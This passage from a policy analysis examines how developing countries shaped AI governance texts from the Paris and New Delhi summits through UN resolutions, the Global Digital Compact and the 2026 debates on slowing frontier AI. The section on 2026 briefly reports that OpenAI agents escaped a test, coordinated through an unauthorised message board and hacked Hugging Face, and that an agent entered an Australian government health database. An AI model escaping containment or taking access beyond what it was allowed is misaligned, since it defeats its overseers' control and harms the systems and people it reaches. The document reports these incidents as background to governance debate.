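France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around five subjects: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. President Emmanuel Macron also used the summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

The AI Action Summit drew participants from more than 100 countries. The first priority in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is to make AI accessible and so reduce digital divides. The signatories also stressed that helping developing countries build AI capacity was urgent. They praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the statement contains none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped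 to propose by then.

ThePrint reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed, while The Wire reported 61 countries, including China, France and India. Both reported that the United States and Britain had refused to sign.

Their reasons differed. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. Neither government was defending the priorities of the Global South.

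India co-chaired the Paris summit, so France did not change the theme alone. But in the only Indian position that The Wire reports from Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "governance and standards" that would manage AI's risks and uphold shared values, which does not suggest hostility to rules.

### What India wanted from New Delhi

India moved the summits much further towards development. Its organisers arranged their summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups on subjects such as skills, energy use and access to computing power. They wanted governments to discuss how farmers, clinics and schools could use AI, and spent less time on who was building the most capable model.

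*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt at a "third way" between the competing visions of the major AI powers. Singh and colleagues work at Carnegie India, a New Delhi research centre that helped one of the summit's working groups, and they generally write warmly of the result.

India preferred light regulation of AI development but imposed a strict rule on AI's use. Its national AI guidelines, published three months before the summit, include "innovation over restraint" among their principles and rely mostly on existing laws. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also spoke of mitigating AI's risks, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Days before the delegates arrived, his ministry told social media platforms to take down AI-generated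 content within three hours of the authorities flagging it, as DW reported.

India also had commercial and diplomatic aims. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment around the summit, most of it pledged by the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani. Alongside the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure AI supply chains. It also signed a declaration with the United States that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). India is a large country hoping to build an AI industry with American partners, and Chad or Benin would share only some of its interests.

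### The New Delhi declaration

The declaration opens with the participants' belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The participants recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, so that all countries could "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". They called "meaningful and affordable connectivity" a prerequisite, and asked for training for workers and public officials, more research infrastructure, and energy-efficient systems.

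The declaration uses weak verbs throughout. On access to computing power, data and models, participants "take note" of a charter on spreading AI more democratically, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages, and no government promised any money in it. Commentators at Tech Policy Press, who have long supported open-source software, complained that the declaration contains no concrete commitments even on that subject.

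The nearest thing to a safety provision in the declaration is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The participants wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They did not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, thresholds or loss of human control. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the declaration's "gaping silences".

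The companies' promises changed in the same way. In New Delhi, 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. The testing promise has some value for safety as well as access. But neither promise would require a company to hold back a model, whereas the Seoul commitments could.

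### Who endorsed the declaration

Vaishnaw said during the summit that he expected at least 70 signatories, according to Time. The Indian government then delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported on the day of release that 86 countries had signed. An early copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the official list to 92 signatories, 90 of them states.

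This was the broadest support for any text in the summit series. The supporters included the United States, China, Russia and Britain, as well as countries that had signed nothing at Bletchley or Seoul, such as Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia, Nepal and Tanzania.

But only 42 of the 90 states belong to the G77, less than a third of the group's members. Twelve are African. Nigeria and South Africa, the continent's two largest economies outside North Africa, did not endorse the declaration, and neither did Pakistan, Argentina or Vietnam. Delegations from more than 100 countries came to New Delhi, so at least ten of those countries did not endorse the text, and some of the missing states may not have sent a delegation. A state's absence is not reliable evidence of its views on safety, but so many are missing that the declaration is a poor guide to what the Global South as a whole thinks.

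### What happened to red lines

The declaration contains no red lines on capabilities or uses. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, also contains none and is almost identical to the final text. So if any government had asked for a red line, its request had failed at least six days before the summit opened.

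It is not clear that any government did ask. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a detailed account by an American consultancy, mentions no such request, and neither do Singh and colleagues in their essay on how the summits treated safety. DGA Group reports that people at side events talked a lot about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Political and industry leaders largely left these subjects out of their high-level public discussions. The people most worried about severe risk came to New Delhi in large numbers, but the text that governments signed had been more or less settled before they arrived.

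The evidence about the word "safety" is better. India's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, intended mainly for the Global South. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, its planned contents included evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. By the February draft, the proposal had become the Trusted AI Commons, and the heading above it had changed from "Safe" to "Secure".

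DGA Group says the renaming happened during negotiations and that external pressure appears to have softened parts of the declaration. It gives the loss of "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's address, as another example. It does not name the governments that applied the pressure. The most likely source is the United States, whose delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI, but this is an inference. An Indian working group had included "safety" in its proposal, and another party seems to have wanted it removed.

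### Whether the South turned the summits away from safety

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four summits' main texts and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count must include related wording, because the exact phrase occurs only four times in the body of the Bletchley declaration. By this count, the largest drop came between Seoul and Paris. The thresholds also disappeared in Paris, and they mattered much more for capability limits than how often the texts mentioned safety.

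Britain and the United States, which had done most to start the summit series, had also changed course by the time India became host. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after that summit, and in June the United States replaced its own safety institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies still test models for dangers such as biological weapons, but their names no longer include the word "safety", which is also missing from the New Delhi declaration.

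India's choices still made a difference. A host decides what working groups discuss and what leaders hear, and India could have revived the unfinished work on thresholds. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that India did not push for safety in the declaration. India also seems to have cared a great deal about the number of signatories, which gave every reluctant government, especially the American one, a chance to weaken the text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, told the news agency AFP that the US endorsement, after its refusal in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

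Britain rejected the Paris statement partly because it did not address national security enough, but a year later it endorsed a declaration with only a vague paragraph on the security of AI systems. By then, Britain was evidently willing to sign a text that required very little.

France had shown that a host could publish a statement without American support. India could have done the same and restored the Seoul thresholds, but the stronger text would have lacked the support of the country where most frontier developers are based, and would probably have had fewer signatures overall. India chose broader support, as many hosts would have. A Northern government hosting the 2026 summit would have faced the same American position and inherited a summit series that had already dropped the thresholds.

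Without India as host, the summit would probably have put less emphasis on access. There might have been no charter on the diffusion of AI, no company promises on under-represented languages, and fewer signatures from countries like Nepal and Tanzania. None of these additions required removing severe risk from the agenda, since the Seoul ministers had included both access and severe risk in one statement. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027 and the Emirates the one after that, so it will soon be possible to compare India with another host from each side of the divide.

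## How UN negotiations put capacity-building in the text and left prohibitions out

Developing countries make up most of the UN's 193 members, so their priorities should count for more in the General Assembly than at an invitation-only summit. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI, all without a vote. To reach consensus, delegations revise a draft until nobody objects strongly enough to ask for a vote. The G77 can hold out for a sentence it wants, but the United States or Russia can do the same to get one deleted. Several of the drafts are public, so readers can see what negotiators cut, though usually not who asked for it.

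### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States drafted the first text, Resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024. Its title links "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to sustainable development. *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (Wang, 2026) reports that states agreed to put people first at every stage from design to use. The British newspaper Morning Star reported 123 co-sponsors, including China.

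Of the four texts, the resolution comes closest to a prohibition. In it, states called on one another to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. The clause restricts use but does not name any specific uses. A government that scores its citizens can therefore claim that its system complies, and no one is responsible for challenging that claim. The clause also does not limit capabilities, since companies remain free to build and release any system.

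Still, many developing states co-sponsored the text and none blocked it. So in spring 2024 they could accept a sentence ruling out some uses of AI, at least when it was vague and came with promises of help.

China drafted the second text, Resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, which is entirely about capacity-building. ECNS puts the number of co-sponsors at 143, twenty more than the American resolution had. In the Chinese text, states asked the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI and based cooperation on principles such as equality and mutual benefit, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). They did not name any use of AI that governments should give up. Such a clause would not obviously belong in a resolution about training and technology transfer, so its absence is weak evidence of what the co-sponsors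 thought of prohibitions.

Well over half of the UN's members co-sponsored each of the two resolutions, an American one on trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on capacity-building, so the lists of co-sponsors must overlap heavily. States give up nothing by co-sponsoring a resolution, and most developing states evidently saw no need to choose between the two.

### The Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact took much longer to negotiate. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the talks, writing the drafts and revising them after hearing from delegations. World leaders adopted the compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. It lists five objectives, with closing digital divides first and AI governance last.

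Developing countries had reason to like the first version. The South Centre (2024) noted that it went beyond the UN's older agenda of internet governance to cover development cooperation and "AI compute, data, talent and benchmarks". In the final text, governments committed to connect the 2.6 billion people then offline and to develop open AI models that anyone could use. They also asked for the report on voluntary financing that later produced the proposal for a Global Fund for AI.

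But the negotiators weakened some of the promises on access and some of the language on safety and ethics. The table compares the final Compact with the UN's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024), dated 1 April, and its *Global Digital Compact rev. 2* (2024), dated 26 June.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | Governments promote it (April) | Governments promote it "on mutually agreed terms" |
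| Finance for developing countries | The opening asks for "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation" (June) | The opening omits this sentence |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Governments "commit to adhere" to it (April) | Governments take it into account |
| The Scientific Panel | Reports every six months and gives early warning if necessary (April) | Assesses risks and opportunities, with the details left for later |
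| The Global Dialogue | Promotes safety standards developed through the AI safety summits (April) | Discusses AI governance, with the details left for later |

The G77 got its subjects into the adopted Compact, but in somewhat weaker language. "Means of implementation", the UN's phrase for money, technology and training, still appears in a later principle about partnerships, but without the words "adequate" and "predictable". The phrase "mutually agreed terms" means that the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it.

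The first draft came closest to prohibiting specific uses of AI in its line about UNESCO. UNESCO's recommendation calls for bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, so a promise to adhere to it would have brought both bans into the Compact by reference. It is unclear who asked for the weaker wording. It may have been the United States, which was not a member of UNESCO when the recommendation was adopted, or a government that conducts mass surveillance.

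Two requests for more explicit prohibitions came from campaigners rather than from a developing country's government, and neither succeeded. In April 2024 Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) proposed naming the uses that states should give up under the American resolution, such as social scoring and some forms of biometric identification. In July, in a joint letter published by ECNL (2024), a European non-profit law centre, civil-society groups complained that the draft at the time did not recognise the need for states to refrain from mass surveillance.

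Governments promised in the Compact to refrain from internet shutdowns, but they never agreed to a prohibition concerning AI. *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, from Digital Watch, a DiploFoundation observatory that follows UN talks on technology, records that the second revision also added a promise not to restrict the flow of information in ways that break international law. (DiploFoundation is a Swiss-Maltese organisation.) Several governments that signed have since shut down the internet, so the difficulty of keeping a prohibition did not prevent states from agreeing to it.

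On 12 July 2024 the co-facilitators circulated a third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless somebody objects by a deadline. By 16 July both rich and poor countries had objected, including the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to *Error 404* (2024), an analyst's blog post on the negotiation. This last stage of the talks is the hardest to follow because the co-facilitators never officially published the draft, which leaked, and shut non-governmental groups out of the formal talks that followed. Critics of the outcome, whose views are summarised in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, say that successive revisions made the wording vaguer to secure consensus.

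Russia made a final attempt to amend the Pact on the day it was adopted, with Belarus and North Korea among the amendment's sponsors. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) calls the amendment an attempt to derail the agreement. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, defended a text that made promises to them by moving that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and a large majority agreed.

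### The resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue

The Compact provided for a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue but left their design to a further resolution. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks on that resolution from January 2025, and again one of the two came from a developing country.

Their draft of 15 May 2025 proposed a Plenary on AI, a permanent body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. It also called for the Dialogue's co-chairs to hold consultations at its New York meeting on a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The draft contained no red lines, but a standing body and a negotiated declaration would have given governments a regular opportunity to propose them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later included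 an Assembly text on red lines among its hoped-for outcomes.

CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the revision three weeks later removed the Plenary and the Dialogue's explicit mandate. The new version, published by the UN (2025), does not mention a declaration. It offers a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact due in 2027. It also requires the Panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can report that a capability is dangerous but cannot recommend that states ban it.

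A third draft, dated 24 June, revived part of the idea by asking for a separate resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review. It also added open-source software, open data and open models to the Dialogue's themes, a gain for countries that rely on free models, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The adopted resolution only has the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue consult governments on common understandings about priorities, instead of calling for a separate resolution.

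CADE and Digital Watch describe these changes without attributing them to any government. The speeches at the adoption of Resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025, give some clues. The UN reported that Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", which should not be mistaken for giving up its core priorities of robust capacity-building and meaningful participation. Denmark's delegate said that the European Union had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and the involvement of non-government groups. A permanent intergovernmental body fits the G77's usual preferences better than the EU's, so it is a reasonable guess that the Plenary on AI was one of the G77's concessions. If so, developing states gave up a forum in which someone could have proposed limits, rather than blocking one.

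Under the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue each have two co-chairs, one of them from a developing country. The resolution also gave the Dialogue a purpose that developing countries could support, which is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Participants are to discuss cooperation and exchange experience, and none of the Dialogue's seven themes concerns prohibited uses or capabilities.

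The United States let Resolution 79/325 pass but voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to AP (2026). The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The United States, home to most frontier developers, would presumably object more to a UN ban than to a non-prescriptive panel of scientists. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel alongside China, Russia and many developing countries, so the vote did not divide developed from developing countries.

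### The exclusion of military AI

All four texts leave out military AI, which the Assembly deals with separately. The Compact's drafts introduced this exclusion gradually. The first draft mentioned "non-military AI safety" in one clause about the Dialogue, and by the second revision the text used the phrase "non-military domain" more generally.

This is partly because the Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament and security, and military AI has its own resolutions there. In November 2024 the committee approved one by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and six states abstaining, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Even that text is partly about capacity-building, with states resolving to bridge the divides between countries in responsible military AI and to share knowledge with developing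 countries. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and did not ban anything.

Because the Global Dialogue excludes military AI, it cannot take up two of the best-known proposed red lines, against autonomous killing and against giving AI authority over nuclear launches. Limits on the capabilities that worry scientists most are still within its scope, since civilian systems can have those capabilities. A commercial model that can copy itself to other computers is a civilian system, and so is a chatbot that could explain to a customer how to culture a pathogen, even if the customer wants a weapon. A delegation could have raised either at the Dialogue under the heading of safety. The military exclusion therefore helps to explain why some use prohibitions are missing from these texts, but does little to explain the absence of capability limits.

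### The first Global Dialogue

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Only 75 countries had taken part in any of the seven international initiatives that the UN's advisory body had examined two years earlier, so judged by attendance alone, the meeting addressed much of the complaint about exclusion.

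Expectations for the outcome of the Geneva meeting were lower. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that López hoped for tangible results, while Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the meeting a "dialogue of dialogues". Officials stressed that it would complement existing efforts, not centralise them.

According to IISD (2026), a Canada-based research institute that reports on UN meetings, Guterres gave the delegates four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists four sessions, which covered AI divides and capacity-building; safe and trustworthy AI; human rights, transparency and human oversight; and AI's opportunities and its social and economic effects. Red lines had no session of their own because the organisers based the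 programme on the themes in Resolution 79/325.

Judging by CADE's account, the co-chairs' summary treats the four priorities very unevenly and gives capacity the most attention. The co-chairs wrote that countries need to move beyond access to AI and gain the ability to develop, shape and govern it. They also recorded calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. This is close to what the G77 had asked for in Geneva.

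Safety appears mostly as interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, counts interoperability among the summary's central themes. Compatible rules save companies money and may help regulators share test results, but they need not prohibit anything. The session on human rights included transparency, and CADE lists the protection of rights and of children among the recurring themes, but not red lines.

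The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, did not have to negotiate their summary, so they could have featured red lines without the agreement of 163 delegations. If they gave the subject little room, the most likely reason is that few delegations had raised it. That would mean most governments were silent on red lines, and there is no report of a delegation in Geneva speaking against Guterres's second priority.

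Organisations from the developing world asked for different things. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the intergovernmental South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress on promises already made. Two networks of Southern civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called in a single statement for a shared public computing facility and an urgent worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI that poses a high risk to human rights. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) lists their examples of such AI, which are remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The moratorium would cover these kinds of uses but would not restrict frontier models themselves.

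### The competition for Southern support

The leading powers were recruiting their own partners while the UN was organising a meeting for everyone. In mid-July 2026, about a week after the Dialogue, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with Guterres present. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. ECNS describes WAICO's mandate as coordinating a global framework for AI governance and building capacity in the Global South. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

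Schoemaker, who works on technology at a UN University research centre, classes WAICO as a cooperation body, not a rule-making one. Its members can expect training and partnerships, and there is no sign that joining obliges them to accept any limit on AI. This makes it more like the proposed Global Fund for AI than the Montreal Protocol. Its 29 members are a fifth of the number of states that co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution. Joining an organisation led by one of the two AI powers is a bigger commitment than co-sponsoring a resolution, and most developing states had not joined.

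The United States has offered supply chains and products. Lovelace told the Assembly that Washington would back "like-minded nations" that develop AI in line with shared values, and it is doing so for chips and minerals through the Pax Silica scheme. American language models already drew about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%, according to an analysis by the research organisation RAND that Lean cites. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, brought India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea into that group's discussions on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026).

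A government in Jakarta or Nairobi benefits from this rivalry as long as each side keeps bidding. No bidder has an obvious reason to bring up a prohibition, because a rival could then offer the same chips or training without one. Schoemaker is less optimistic about the bargaining, arguing that each of these clubs chooses its own members and that countries with little to trade end up accepting computing power and standards on terms they cannot set. He calls the result "dependency with better access" and thinks it explains why the states with the least leverage defend the UN most strongly.

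China and the United States also disagree openly about limits. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that rejecting international rules would serve some major powers' attempts to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

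### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia tried to turn the access agenda into its own resolution. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft on supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. The date and the draft's full title come from Russia's UN mission, as quoted in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

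The draft has 13 paragraphs. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing nations and leaves out military uses. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes the draft as saying that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle, wording that closely follows the American resolution of March 2024. No account of the draft mentions a limit on capabilities or a ban on any use. The military exclusion suited the draft's sponsors, since four of the five had voted against or abstained on the First Committee's 2024 resolution on military AI.

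The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against. Russian media, relying on their country's news agencies, reported 42 abstentions, but the UN's press release gives 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The UN's figure is the better one to use. It also brings the total to 183 countries, the same number that voted that day on a text about sand and dust storms.

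The committee rarely divides like this over technology. In 2025 only Argentina and the United States voted against its regular resolution on information technology for development, and Israel abstained (UN 2025, roll call). That resolution also aims to help poorer countries catch up, and European governments voted for it, so their votes against the Russian draft are hard to read as a rejection of access.

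| Region | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Burkina Faso, Egypt | | Zambia |
| Asia and the Middle East | China, India, Iran, North Korea, Qatar | Japan | |
| Latin America | Brazil, Mexico, Nicaragua | Paraguay | |
| Europe, North America and Oceania | Belarus, Russia | The United States, Britain, Canada, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand, the EU's members | |

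The table contains only the countries whose position the press reported, and it assumes that the EU's 27 members voted together. If they did, it accounts for 36 of the 57 votes against. It covers far fewer of the votes in favour, but the total in favour still limits how many developing countries in the G77 could have supported the draft. Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted for it and are not in the G77, so at most 76 of the votes in favour came from the group. At least 58 of its 134 members therefore voted against the draft, abstained or did not vote.

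On the same day, the committee approved a resolution on international trade and development by 134 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. At least 55 states must have supported the trade text but not the Russian one. Some of them probably did not want to side with Russia on any subject, since the war in Ukraine had been a reason for caution in UN votes since 2022. Others may have thought the draft unnecessary because the Panel and the Dialogue already existed.

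The stated objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural, and Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus. The United States made a more substantive objection, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed all these objections as a pretext for delaying decisions on sharing technology.

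Even developing countries with doubts wanted more attention to access. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real role in creating AI and setting its rules.

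The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December 2026. The more important negotiation is the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Schoemaker points out that its scope depends on the co-facilitators appointed by the Assembly's president. If they limit the review to the Compact's existing paragraphs, delegations will have no prohibition on AI to review. A broader review would let any government propose one, and the G77 would have to respond.

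## How developing states answered the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

The UN's main AI texts of 2024 and 2025 contained no limit on frontier AI, so developing states rarely had to take a position on one. By September 2026 the subject was hard to avoid. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes both incidents and the growing calls to slow frontier development, some of them from the heads of AI companies, as the background to that month's UN debates.

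In the UN General Assembly's general debate, where leaders speak in turn, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

In September, France, as president of the Security Council, called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. The meeting was only a briefing and required no vote.

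ABC Color's *Los miembros no permanentes de Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU* (2026) lists the ten elected members of the UN Security Council, seven of which belong to the G77: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so these seven could have blocked one by acting together, though the United States could have done so alone with its veto.

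Four people from outside government briefed the Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify that states kept their promises, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep those systems safe. Bengio asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

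The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked. He warned that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he called for more open-source AI as the remedy. This was closer to what developing countries had been saying than anything the other three speakers proposed.

### Argentina, Nigeria and India

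President Javier Milei of Argentina came closest to rejecting limits outright. He promised the Assembly that Argentina would not regulate AI preemptively and offered AI companies limited liability and tax benefits, as Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026) reported. He argued that giving the state control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create.

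Milei was referring to officials, not rich countries, so his objection differs from the entrenchment argument, though it sounds similar. He said that the West had to lead the development of AI and that he fully shared President Trump's vision on this. A government worried about being left behind would be unlikely to ask the leading countries to stay ahead. Argentina's objection would apply to any regulation, including a rule that helped latecomers.

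Most of Milei's reasoning was about jobs. The world had about 800 million people at the start of the industrial revolution, he said, and if the number of jobs had never grown, more than 90% of people would now be unemployed. Río Negro's *Carrera por la Inteligencia Artificial* quotes him as saying that dystopian scenarios used to spread fear make no economic sense. This is a reasonable response to predictions of permanent mass unemployment, although past revolutions do not guarantee the result of this one. Milei's argument does not address other concerns, such as AI agents breaking into a hospital's computers.

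Nigerian Vice-President Kashim Shettima, reading a speech for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) fairly describes this as pushing back against a risk-first approach. But the complete text, in Naija News' *Full Speech* (2026), is milder than the quotation suggests. Only two paragraphs are about AI, and neither mentions pacing, regulation or an international limit.

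Shettima compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. If the danger of a tool comes from its users' intentions, the obvious remedy is a rule about its use, and nothing he said would stop Nigeria from supporting one. The comparison works less well for capability limits because a knife cannot act on its own, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

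The rest of the speech makes it even harder to count Nigeria as an opponent of international limits. Shettima repeated his country's commitment to the Paris climate agreement and its goal of net-zero emissions by 2060, and he asked for technology transfer and finance in return. He also said that cyberattackers exploit the gaps between countries' responses. In 2024, Nigeria had signed the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe AI risk. Still, a government that calls the fear of AI paranoia is unlikely to put much effort into a treaty to limit AI.

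Forecasts of AI's economic benefits may explain some of the impatience. The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on power, connectivity and skills. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund had estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, under the right circumstances. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports both forecasts, which imply very different costs for a slowdown. If the 4% arrived evenly, delaying all of it by a year would leave the region's economy about 0.4% smaller than otherwise. Slowing only frontier AI would probably cost less, because clinics and firms could keep adopting existing models. An official who believed the World Bank's more hopeful scenario would expect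 a much larger loss.

According to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*, India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly on 26 September that each nation has the right to shape its AI "ecosystem" by developing its own models, and warned that the misuse of AI was sharpening bias. He did not discuss the pace of AI development.

India's principle may conflict with some limits and not others. A ban on self-replicating models would still let a company in Bengaluru build a good model for Tamil or Marathi, but an exclusive licence or a freeze might not. At a separate meeting, Jaishankar urged Global South countries to make sure that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", Outlook India reported, and offered to share tools developed in India. He evidently wanted to protect India's freedom to build, but he did not say how much of that freedom India would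 give up for safety.

### Pakistan's conditions for a slower pace

Pakistan gave the most developed answer to the calls for pacing, and its diagnosis was much the same as Amodei's. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took the calls seriously. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), he welcomed the growing recognition that no company or country could manage the risks alone, and that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely.

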